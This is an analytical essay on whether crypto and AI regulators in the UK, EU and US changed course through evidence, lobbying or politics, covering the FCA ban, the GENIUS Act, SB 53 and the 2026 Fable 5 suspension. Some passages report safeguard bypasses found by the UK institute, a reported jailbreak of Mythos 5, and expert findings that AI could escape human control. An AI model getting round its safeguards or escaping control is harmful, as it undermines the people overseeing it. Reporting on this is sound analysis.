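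The FCA's *Prohibiting the sale to retail clients of investment products that reference cryptoassets* (2020) argued mainly that retail clients could not reliably value these products. Opponents of the ban had submitted models for valuing crypto-assets, but the FCA found that the models' valuations of the same asset ranged from $0 to $50,000.

Opponents also complained that the FCA had compared bitcoin prices over only 14 days and on disreputable exchanges. The agency repeated the comparison using about four years of data from five exchanges that an industry body had verified, and still found periods when prices differed by more than $1,500. Using other new data, it cut its estimate of the consumer losses a ban would prevent from £75–234 million a year to £19–101 million. The FCA responded as a learning regulator should, by retesting its claims and correcting a figure that had favoured its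 own proposal.

The FCA's case against the notes was weaker. Between June 2015 and April 2019, 60% of retail accounts made a profit on them, and clients as a group gained £122.5 million. The gains were very uneven, with 256 clients making £111 million. The FCA based its revised estimate on April 2018 to December 2019, when 57% of accounts lost money and clients as a group lost £2.7 million, because it thought the boom of 2017 was unlikely to recur. This may have been sensible, but starting the period after a price peak made the notes look worse.

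About 97% of the 527 responses opposed the ban. The FCA went ahead anyway but promised to consider a review if it saw "robust evidence" that the market had changed in ways that dealt with the causes of harm.

### Which findings the FCA re-examined

In June 2025 the FCA proposed letting retail clients buy crypto notes that trade on recognised UK exchanges. It allowed this from 8 October but kept the ban on derivatives. The table compares the FCA's 2020 findings with its *Quarterly Consultation CP25/16* (2025) and its announcement of the final decision, in which it described the products as "more mainstream and better understood" (FCA, 2025).

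| Finding in 2020 | Treatment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Retail clients cannot reliably value crypto-assets | No new analysis |
| Prices are extremely volatile | The FCA accepted that this was still true |
| Crime and market abuse are common | The FCA accepted that crime risks remained, but pointed to newer rules |
| Retail clients understand the products poorly | The FCA said understanding had improved, without citing a survey |
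| The products meet no legitimate investment need | The FCA stressed consumer choice instead |
| Most clients lose money outside a boom | No new client data |

The evidence the FCA published for lifting the ban fell short of the standard it had set in 2020. In the consultation chapter on the notes, the FCA counted a longer trading history in their favour but did not mention the collapses of TerraUSD and FTX, both of which happened after the ban began. An agency that was simply learning should have discussed those collapses too.

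Some of the FCA's reasons for readmitting the notes also predated the ban. It cited its powers over money laundering by crypto firms, which date from January 2020, a year before the ban took effect. In 2020 it had considered the European rules behind those powers and concluded that they would not prevent abusive trading or theft. It also knew then that the notes came with a prospectus, traded on an exchange and had no leverage, but judged these protections insufficient. In 2025 it cited the same features to explain why the notes could return and derivatives could not.

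The most persuasive reason was that people could already buy bitcoin directly, along with riskier products that the FCA did not fully regulate. If so, banning a listed note protects few people and may push some towards something worse. This judgement is about the ban's effect, and it can be right even if bitcoin is as dangerous as ever. Opponents had made the argument in 2019, when the FCA thought a ban would still protect most consumers. The argument had since become stronger because more people owned crypto. FCA surveys found that ownership among UK adults rose from about 4% in 2021 to 12% in 2024, though the consultation chapter did not use these figures.

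### Growth, industry contact and the consumer panel

The timing suggests that politics mattered. In November 2024 the Treasury sent the FCA its recommendations on economic policy, and in January 2025 the FCA wrote to the prime minister about supporting growth. The FCA put the aim of supporting UK growth and competitiveness in the headline of its June press release, and noted that similar products were already on sale abroad. It had opened the notes to professional investors in March 2024, two months after the SEC approved bitcoin funds.

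The agency was also in close contact with the industry. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 132* (2025) reports that it approached about 75 firms through a webinar and individual meetings. In their *Response to the Public Consultations* (2025), the crypto trade bodies GDF and CCI thanked the FCA for its "targeted roundtables". About 95% of respondents supported lifting the ban on the notes. But the industry had been similarly united in 2019 and had lost, so the balance of responses cannot explain why the FCA changed its position.

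The industry also did not get everything it asked for. More than half of the respondents wanted the FCA to readmit other crypto products, but it refused. It also required risk warnings and checks on whether customers understood the notes, and excluded them from the scheme that compensates customers of failed financial firms. 21Shares (2025), which issues such products, called even the relaxed rules "highly protectionist".

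The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2025), which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, accepted that oversight had improved. But it did not think the FCA had sufficiently addressed its original concerns about volatility, valuation, consumer understanding and crime. The panel's disagreement does not prove that industry contact swayed the FCA, because a consumer body may have been more worried from the start.

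The evidence suggests that the FCA changed its stance more than it lowered its assessment of the risk. It openly accepted that the notes would remain risky. The strongest reason to suspect drift is its claim that people now understood the notes better, because it published no evidence for this. But that lack of evidence does not show that companies were the cause.

The FCA may also learn less from this decision than it could. It published no cost-benefit analysis, because it expected the change to add little or nothing to costs. In 2020 it had counted customers' avoided losses as the main benefit of the ban, so by the same method it should have counted new losses as a cost of lifting the ban. The FCA also classed the decision as minor, which exempted it from the usual requirement to monitor new rules. Without data on how retail clients fare, nobody can check whether the warnings work.

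The agency continued in the same direction in June 2026, when it proposed letting authorised investment funds hold up to 10% of their assets in crypto notes, CoinGeek reported. Under that proposal, some people who never chose to buy crypto could own a little of it through a fund.

### When US companies want rules

Until recently the states made most US rules on crypto. *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements, examines what drove those rules. It counts how many of 15 kinds of crypto law each state had in each month from 2010 to 2022. It then compares this count with the previous month's complaints about virtual currencies to the federal consumer bureau and the previous month's spending on crypto lobbying.

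Complaints and lobbying were both associated with more laws. An extra complaint per million residents was associated with about 25% more laws. The link with lobbying was much stronger in "financial hubs", the half of the states with the largest finance and insurance sectors. There, an extra ten cents of lobbying per resident was associated with about 16% more laws, compared with 0.3% more elsewhere, although the estimate for the hubs is imprecise.

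Aquilina and colleagues suggest that companies wanted rules because rules reassured investors. In 2015 New York introduced the BitLicense, which required crypto businesses to disclose their finances and plans. Two years later, crypto firms in New York had raised about 1.4 times as much capital as similar firms elsewhere, relative to what each group had raised before the licence. The effect was strongest among young firms, which investors find hard to judge. A rule that companies lobbied for can therefore also solve a problem, at least for investors.

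The study does not show that lobbying made regulation stricter. Its count includes tax exemptions, sandboxes and permission for banks to hold crypto, so a state could score highly by giving the industry what it wanted. The lobbying figures also cover federal lobbying, because many states do not publish comparable data, and the study assigns them to the state where each company has its headquarters. Finally, this part of the analysis controls for lasting differences between states but not for nationwide changes over time, so complaints, lobbying and laws could all have increased simply because crypto was growing.

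### The federal reversal

US federal agencies changed direction more sharply than the ECB or the FCA, and in several steps.

| Date | Decision | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Three banking agencies warn banks about crypto | TerraUSD and FTX had collapsed |
| January 2024 | The SEC approves bitcoin funds | The SEC had lost the Grayscale case |
| January and February 2025 | The SEC repeals an accounting rule that discouraged banks from holding customers' crypto, and drops the Coinbase case | Donald Trump had become president and the SEC's leadership had changed |
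| March and April 2025 | The banking agencies withdraw their warning | The same change of government |
| July 2025 | Congress passes the GENIUS Act on stablecoins | Crypto companies had spent heavily on the 2024 elections |

Evidence best explains the first decision. In a joint statement on 3 January 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, cited the previous year's failures and listed dangers including fraud, runs on stablecoins and contagion between crypto companies. They said that issuing or holding crypto-assets on open public networks was very likely to be unsafe for a bank. All three had told banks to notify or consult them about crypto activities even before FTX failed. The failures of Silvergate and Signature in March 2023 supported the warning, although both banks had other weaknesses.

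The SEC approved funds that hold bitcoin because of a court ruling. It had already allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a later date. In August 2023 the judges in the Grayscale case found that the SEC had not explained why it treated funds holding bitcoin itself differently, given how closely bitcoin and futures prices moved together. They required the SEC to treat similar funds consistently, but did not decide whether bitcoin was safe.

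The courts explain much less of what followed. The SEC won important rulings as well as suffering the series of defeats that Au describes. In March 2024 a judge let most of its case against Coinbase proceed, and in April a jury found the company behind TerraUSD liable for fraud. In November a Texas court struck down the SEC's broader definition of a securities dealer, but the agency was not facing certain defeat when it dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025. Au also treats a House bill to reduce the SEC's power over crypto as a decisive victory for the industry, but the bill never became law.

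The election is a better explanation. Gensler left on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. The acting chair, Mark Uyeda, set up a crypto task force the next day, and the SEC repealed the accounting rule on 23 January. The SEC's leadership had changed that week without any change in the evidence about crypto. This was political direction, and voters had a legitimate say in it, though probably few voted mainly on crypto.

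The Federal Reserve's reversal is harder to explain, because six of its seven board members were already in office when it issued the 2023 warning. In April 2025 it said that withdrawing the warning would keep its expectations in line with evolving risks and support innovation, but it published no new analysis of losses with the announcement. Two years without another bank failure linked to crypto may have reassured the board, but so short a period is weak evidence about a rare disaster. Banks also held little crypto, partly because of the warning itself, so that period is a poor guide to what would happen if they held more. The agencies still expected banks to manage crypto risks under ordinary supervision, so the withdrawal does not prove that the agencies thought the risks had gone.

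### What the election money bought

The crypto industry's contributions to political action committees rose from $1.5 million in 2020 to more than $27 million in 2022, according to figures Au cites from OpenSecrets, which tracks US campaign finance. In the 2024 elections, a group of committees called Fairshake, funded mainly by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $130 million. It used about $40 million of that to try to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate's banking committee.

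Brown lost, but he won a larger share of his state's vote than his party's presidential candidate did there, so the money may not have decided the result. Fairshake also backed many candidates who were likely to win anyway, so its success rate is a poor measure of its influence. The spending may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. Members of Congress who saw what happened to Brown had a reason to avoid a fight with the industry, even if the advertisements changed no votes.

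The GENIUS Act is the best place to look for evidence that the industry's political spending changed votes. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30, and the House by 308 to 122. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, too few to overcome a filibuster on their own, so their victory in 2024 cannot fully explain its passage. Some Democrats could have voted for it because they feared the industry would spend against them. Others may have supported it on its merits, because members of both parties had been negotiating over stablecoin rules since 2022.

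Parts of the law reflect the failures of that year. Issuers must back each token with a dollar's worth of cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets, and publish details of their reserves every month. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have priority over other creditors. TerraUSD could not have met the reserve requirement. The law still allows issuers to keep reserves in banks, the practice that caused USDC's trouble, and leaves regulators to set limits on it.

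The industry also gained from the law, which made stablecoins a recognised and supervised product. The president's family had launched its own stablecoin business a few months earlier, so it stood to profit from a law the industry had lobbied for. A law can reflect real evidence and still favour the companies that lobbied for it. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the lobbying left the public worse off, which is difficult because the law sets strict reserve rules.

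Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic saw TerraUSD and FTX fail. The ECB kept warning about stablecoins, the FCA readmitted one product with conditions, and the US agencies withdrew a warning that those failures had prompted. If evidence alone had driven their decisions, their responses should have been more alike. Their different legal duties and markets explain some of the gap, but the US reversal followed the change of government too closely for evidence to be the main cause.

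It is too early to judge the new US approach by its results. The GENIUS Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, and banks are only beginning to use the freedom they gained in 2025.

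## How official judgements of AI risk changed from 2023 to 2026

Official positions on AI have changed as sharply as those on crypto. In 2023 the US government required developers to hand over safety test results. It dropped the requirement in 2025, then forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026. Governments seldom publish how likely they think a disaster is, so surveys of officials are the closest thing to a direct measure of their beliefs.

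### What local officials told surveyors

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 about a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| Share of officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
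| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points. Support for regulation rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, even allowing for the Democrats' higher starting point. The odds of supporting it rose 2.8-fold for Republicans and 1.75-fold for Democrats.

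Direct lobbying is an unlikely cause, because local officials do not oversee AI developers and 57% of them thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. ChatGPT gave them evidence of what AI could do, but little evidence about the long-term harms they expected, such as more surveillance (83%) and more political polarisation (59%). Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

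Hatz and colleagues accept that other events could have contributed to the change. In May 2023, as the second survey began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licences for powerful models. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If companies influenced local officials that spring, they probably made the officials more worried. The most likely explanation for the change is that officials learned about AI's abilities, but the survey cannot separate this from a general change in public mood.

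Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed much more about policy. An election can therefore change the rules even if both parties judge the risks similarly.

The second survey is more than three years old. Most of the evidence for later years comes from orders, laws and speeches, which show officials' positions better than their beliefs.

### The 2023 order and its repeal

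In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their plans and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model on the market was known to have used that much computing power, so the order was mainly a way to collect evidence about future models.

Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries. The film was not evidence of AI risk, though the cloned voices were evidence about fraud. Biden's officials had also met the leading companies' chief executives in May, and in July seven companies had promised the White House that they would test models before release. The order is consistent with officials learning what the technology could do, but the companies'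 own warnings and promises also helped to shape it, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump counted the reporting requirement among Biden's most "radical practices".

Meta, Amazon and Altman each pledged $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in December 2024, and Google and Microsoft each gave the same amount soon afterwards. The repeal came less than six weeks after the first pledge, but the timing alone does not show that technology companies paid for it.

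But Trump had already told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order on his first day. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Gifts made in December 2024 cannot have caused a promise made a year earlier. Companies may instead have given to win the goodwill of a president whose policy they could already predict.

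Political direction is easily the best explanation for Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. Trump announced the policy before the election, carried it out on his first day and had no new study of AI's dangers to point to. The inauguration gifts came too late to explain his promise to repeal the order. However, prominent technology investors backed his campaign in the summer of 2024, and their views may have helped to keep the promise in the platform.

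### Two safety institutes change their names

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

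The new name came three days after the UK and the US declined to sign a joint declaration at the AI summit in Paris, and three and a half weeks after Trump took office. It also suited a British government that was counting on AI for economic growth. The government could have made the change for these reasons without revising its view of the danger. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems. Dropping bias from the list was a choice about which harms mattered to the institute, and ministers published no evidence that bias had become less common. The change looks like political direction, though the case is less clear than for the US repeal because nobody had promised the British change to voters.

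In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute wrote that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took much longer with some newer models. A body that had softened its judgement to please ministers or companies would have had little reason to publish the first finding, and mixed results like those on safeguards are common in honest testing.

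The institute's findings did not lead to a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. By November 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact under which humans would always control AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the call. The institute's findings may have influenced Burnham, but new leaders often have different priorities, and calling for a pact commits the government to very little.

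The US had its own AI Safety Institute, created after Biden's order. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was still to study cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and in its AI plan of July 2025 the administration warned that the most powerful systems might pose new risks in those areas. The administration changed how it spoke about AI and how much it asked of companies, but the dangers it officially listed as gravest stayed much the same.

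### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and companies have contested both sets of duties.

For general-purpose models, 13 independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. About a thousand people and organisations took part. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had better access than everyone else because they had their own workshops. During the drafting, the experts moved large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The final code, published in July 2025, kept four risks on that list: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

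OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The companies did not all want the same thing, so it is hard to say that "the industry" got its way. Pressure from developers could explain the shortened list, but so could the view that a code about catastrophic risks should leave discrimination to other laws.

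The delay to the high-risk duties is easier to trace. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay both sets of duties by two years. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and member states agreed to the delay in 2026.

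| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies got 16 extra months to comply for one group of high-risk systems, 12 for the other and none for general-purpose models. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply before they knew in detail how. It also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on European firms, as did several national governments and Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report on the EU's competitiveness. More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the wider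 package of changes.

The Commission gave no sign in this argument that it had come to see recruitment software or credit scoring as less dangerous. It had learned how ready companies and standards bodies were, so learning about danger is a poor explanation for the delay. Industry pressure and concern about competitiveness clearly contributed, but the late standards would have made some delay attractive even if nobody had lobbied the Commission.

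### California's veto and its second law

California is home to most of the leading US developers, so its laws reach much of the industry. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the AI models that cost the most to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

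Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group led by three academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him.

In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work, report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models. The experts also wrote that, in the three months since their draft, evidence had grown that AI could escape human control or help novices make weapons of mass destruction. Much of the new evidence came from developers' own reports on their models. Exactly a year after vetoing the first bill, Newsom signed a second, SB 53.

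| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations and a training cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plans | Required | Required, and developers must publish them |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
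| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Required |
| Main penalty | Lawsuits, with damages if a model causes severe harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Growing evidence alone does not explain why Newsom vetoed one AI bill and, after an expert review, signed another. The experts did report stronger evidence of danger, which is consistent with learning. But a governor who acted only on that evidence should have wanted a law at least as strong as the bill he had vetoed, and SB 53 is weaker. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, which was the feature Newsom had objected to in 2024, so either he no longer believed that argument or it had never been his main reason for the veto.

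More plausibly, the experts' findings helped persuade Newsom that the state needed a law, while the opposition to SB 1047 limited how much the law could demand. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI pressed for a version that would treat companies as compliant if they followed similar federal or European rules. There is good evidence that companies influenced what the law requires, but it does not show that they changed what Newsom or the experts thought about the danger. Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 partly because he feared that AI companies would leave the state.

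### Why Washington tightened in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration moved consistently towards fewer rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to curb the states' power to regulate AI. But in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to brief the banks.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and cyber defence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted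 partners. Trump added that the order did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

Trump justified the order by saying that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and the order mentions no specific model, test or incident. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, traces the order to Mythos. The order's contents support this explanation. Almost every provision concerns hacking, including those on patching federal computers, sharing information about software flaws and prosecuting people who break into systems with AI. The order contains nothing on biological weapons or models that escape control. The administration may therefore have been responding to a specific fact it had learned about hacking, since it would probably have covered more dangers if it had become more worried about AI in general.

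The administration also acted against its own preferences, since it had promised to leave AI companies alone. A change of course that embarrasses the people who make it is usually better evidence of learning than one they wanted all along. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. If those reports are right, part of the government had direct experience of the model and did not have to rely only on Anthropic's description of it.

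Others interpret the order differently. The Brennan Center (2026) sees it as a compromise between the administration's dislike of regulation and its recognition that AI threatens national security. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order is less of a shift than it seems, because it continues the president's habit of governing through broad personal discretion. Both could be right without weakening the case for learning, since an official can become more worried about a danger and still respond to it in his usual way.

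Industry pressure may explain the length of the review. According to Chatham House, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, which the White House cut to 30 after lobbying. A shorter review weakens the rule, but it does not show that anyone judged the models to be safer. Learning best explains why the order exists, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. The evidence that lobbying shortened the review is weaker, because it is unclear from the reports who lobbied or what they said.

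### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had meanwhile released two new versions of its strongest model: Mythos 5 for selected users, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, for the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

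The evidence behind the order appears to have been a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that this had raised fears about China's access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to contradict its account.

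On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US companies and agencies. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In a letter quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

If both decisions followed from the government's view of the risk, its estimate rose and fell sharply within 18 days, which the known evidence does not justify. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weaknesses of this kind. If attackers could use 20 similar, equally dangerous techniques, blocking one would reduce the danger by only 5%. If the other 19 were tolerable on 30 June, it is hard to see why all 20 had justified a worldwide withdrawal on 12 June. The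 government could answer that a technique already in circulation is more dangerous than one that nobody has found yet. That would justify demanding a quick repair, but it is a weak reason for cutting off hundreds of millions of users in the meantime.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If they already held that opinion on 12 June, the Commerce Department either overruled its own experts or did not consult them.

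Some critics suspect that the administration acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. The company had tried to limit how the military could use its models, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation no US company had received before. On 5 June the administration also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that officials were seriously frightened by the model and argues that the administration was using the law to punish a company it disliked.

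The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this theory. The administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, yet at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in late June only to a small group of approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But the government asked OpenAI in advance, whereas it gave Anthropic an order without warning, so hostility could still explain why it treated Anthropic more harshly.

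The legal basis was also improvised. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not specify which military uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether typing a question into a model and reading the answer counts as receiving an "export". A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration had abolished that rule in May 2025. An agency with a settled view of the danger would probably have prepared better legal tools.

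The withdrawal probably began with real concern about hacking, because Amazon's report gave officials something specific to react to. But learning alone cannot explain a withdrawal so large and so brief. Officials may also have overreacted to one weak piece of evidence or acted out of hostility to Anthropic, and the public record is not enough to choose between these explanations with confidence.

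The order also reduced what other governments could learn about the models. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, which the EU lost within days. Chatham House notes that such restrictions also affect foreign safety institutes. Allied officials therefore had less evidence of their own just as the US government was publicly calling the models dangerous.

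### Voluntary review or licensing?

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may see it or whether participating developers can share models with foreign governments.

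Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues that a government request is hardly voluntary once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and released it widely only after Washington gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics, arguing as soon as Trump signed the order that it would amount to licensing.

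The description is persuasive for June and July. Whether it still applies depends on how often the government has since asked a company to wait and whether any company has refused, and neither is public. According to the Center for American Progress, Biden's order imposed only two main kinds of duty on AI and cloud companies, both small compared with the new system. Trump repealed that order as too burdensome, but within 17 months he had gone further than Biden.

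Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials are learning. The hacking test is classified, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold is or whether it changes after officials meet with a company. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the test because a government that can measure when a model becomes dangerous has a better basis for decisions than Biden's officials had. That benefit is real, but for now only the government can judge how well the test works.

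Axios's *AI+ Government* newsletter describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The uncertainty has made some companies reconsider what they want. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry, which had backed Trump heavily, were longing for regulation like Biden's. If the companies had captured the administration, they had not obtained the policy they wanted.

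### Do AI companies want strict rules for their own advantage?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into political intransigence. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher had set off the new calls for reform, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

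On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept evaluators who work inside the company. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

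Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could easily absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The point about fixed costs is sound in principle, but it applies only to companies that the law covers. If compliance costs $30 million a year, a developer with revenue of $30 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, and a start-up with revenue of $60 million spends half, unless it is exempt. Amodei describes his proposal as legislation for *frontier* AI, and California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. At that level the same cost would be 6% of revenue, which probably wouldn't be enough to keep a company out of the market.

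A law that exempts all small developers will miss some dangers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto. A law that covers every dangerous model will therefore burden some small companies.

Anthropic's position in the market gives critics better grounds for suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leading company may benefit from a general slowdown because its rivals would have less chance to catch up. But the proposed waiting period would most disadvantage the company whose newest model is the most useful for research, which may well be Anthropic.

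A company's actions at its own expense are better evidence of its beliefs than its requests of others. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by about six weeks, which probably costs it something. Karpf observes in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between outside monitors at Anthropic and bank supervisors, because supervisors have an effect only when backed by serious penalties. This was a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme, and the November plan partly answers it by asking Congress to make the duties compulsory.

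Anthropic may also have a motive unrelated to keeping out rivals. On the day it lost Fable 5, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would protect Anthropic from another surprise order. A company can prefer a strict but predictable law to the discretion of officials who dislike it, and the public may benefit from that predictability too.

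By Carpenter and Moss's standards, Sacks's accusation is premature, because policy has not yet moved towards Amodei's plan. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the companies' leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington, which does not suggest that they control policy there. Sacks's background in venture capital might also bias him, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups that strict rules could hurt. People can also accept that AI is dangerous without accepting the companies' solution. Noah (2026) favours regulation in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

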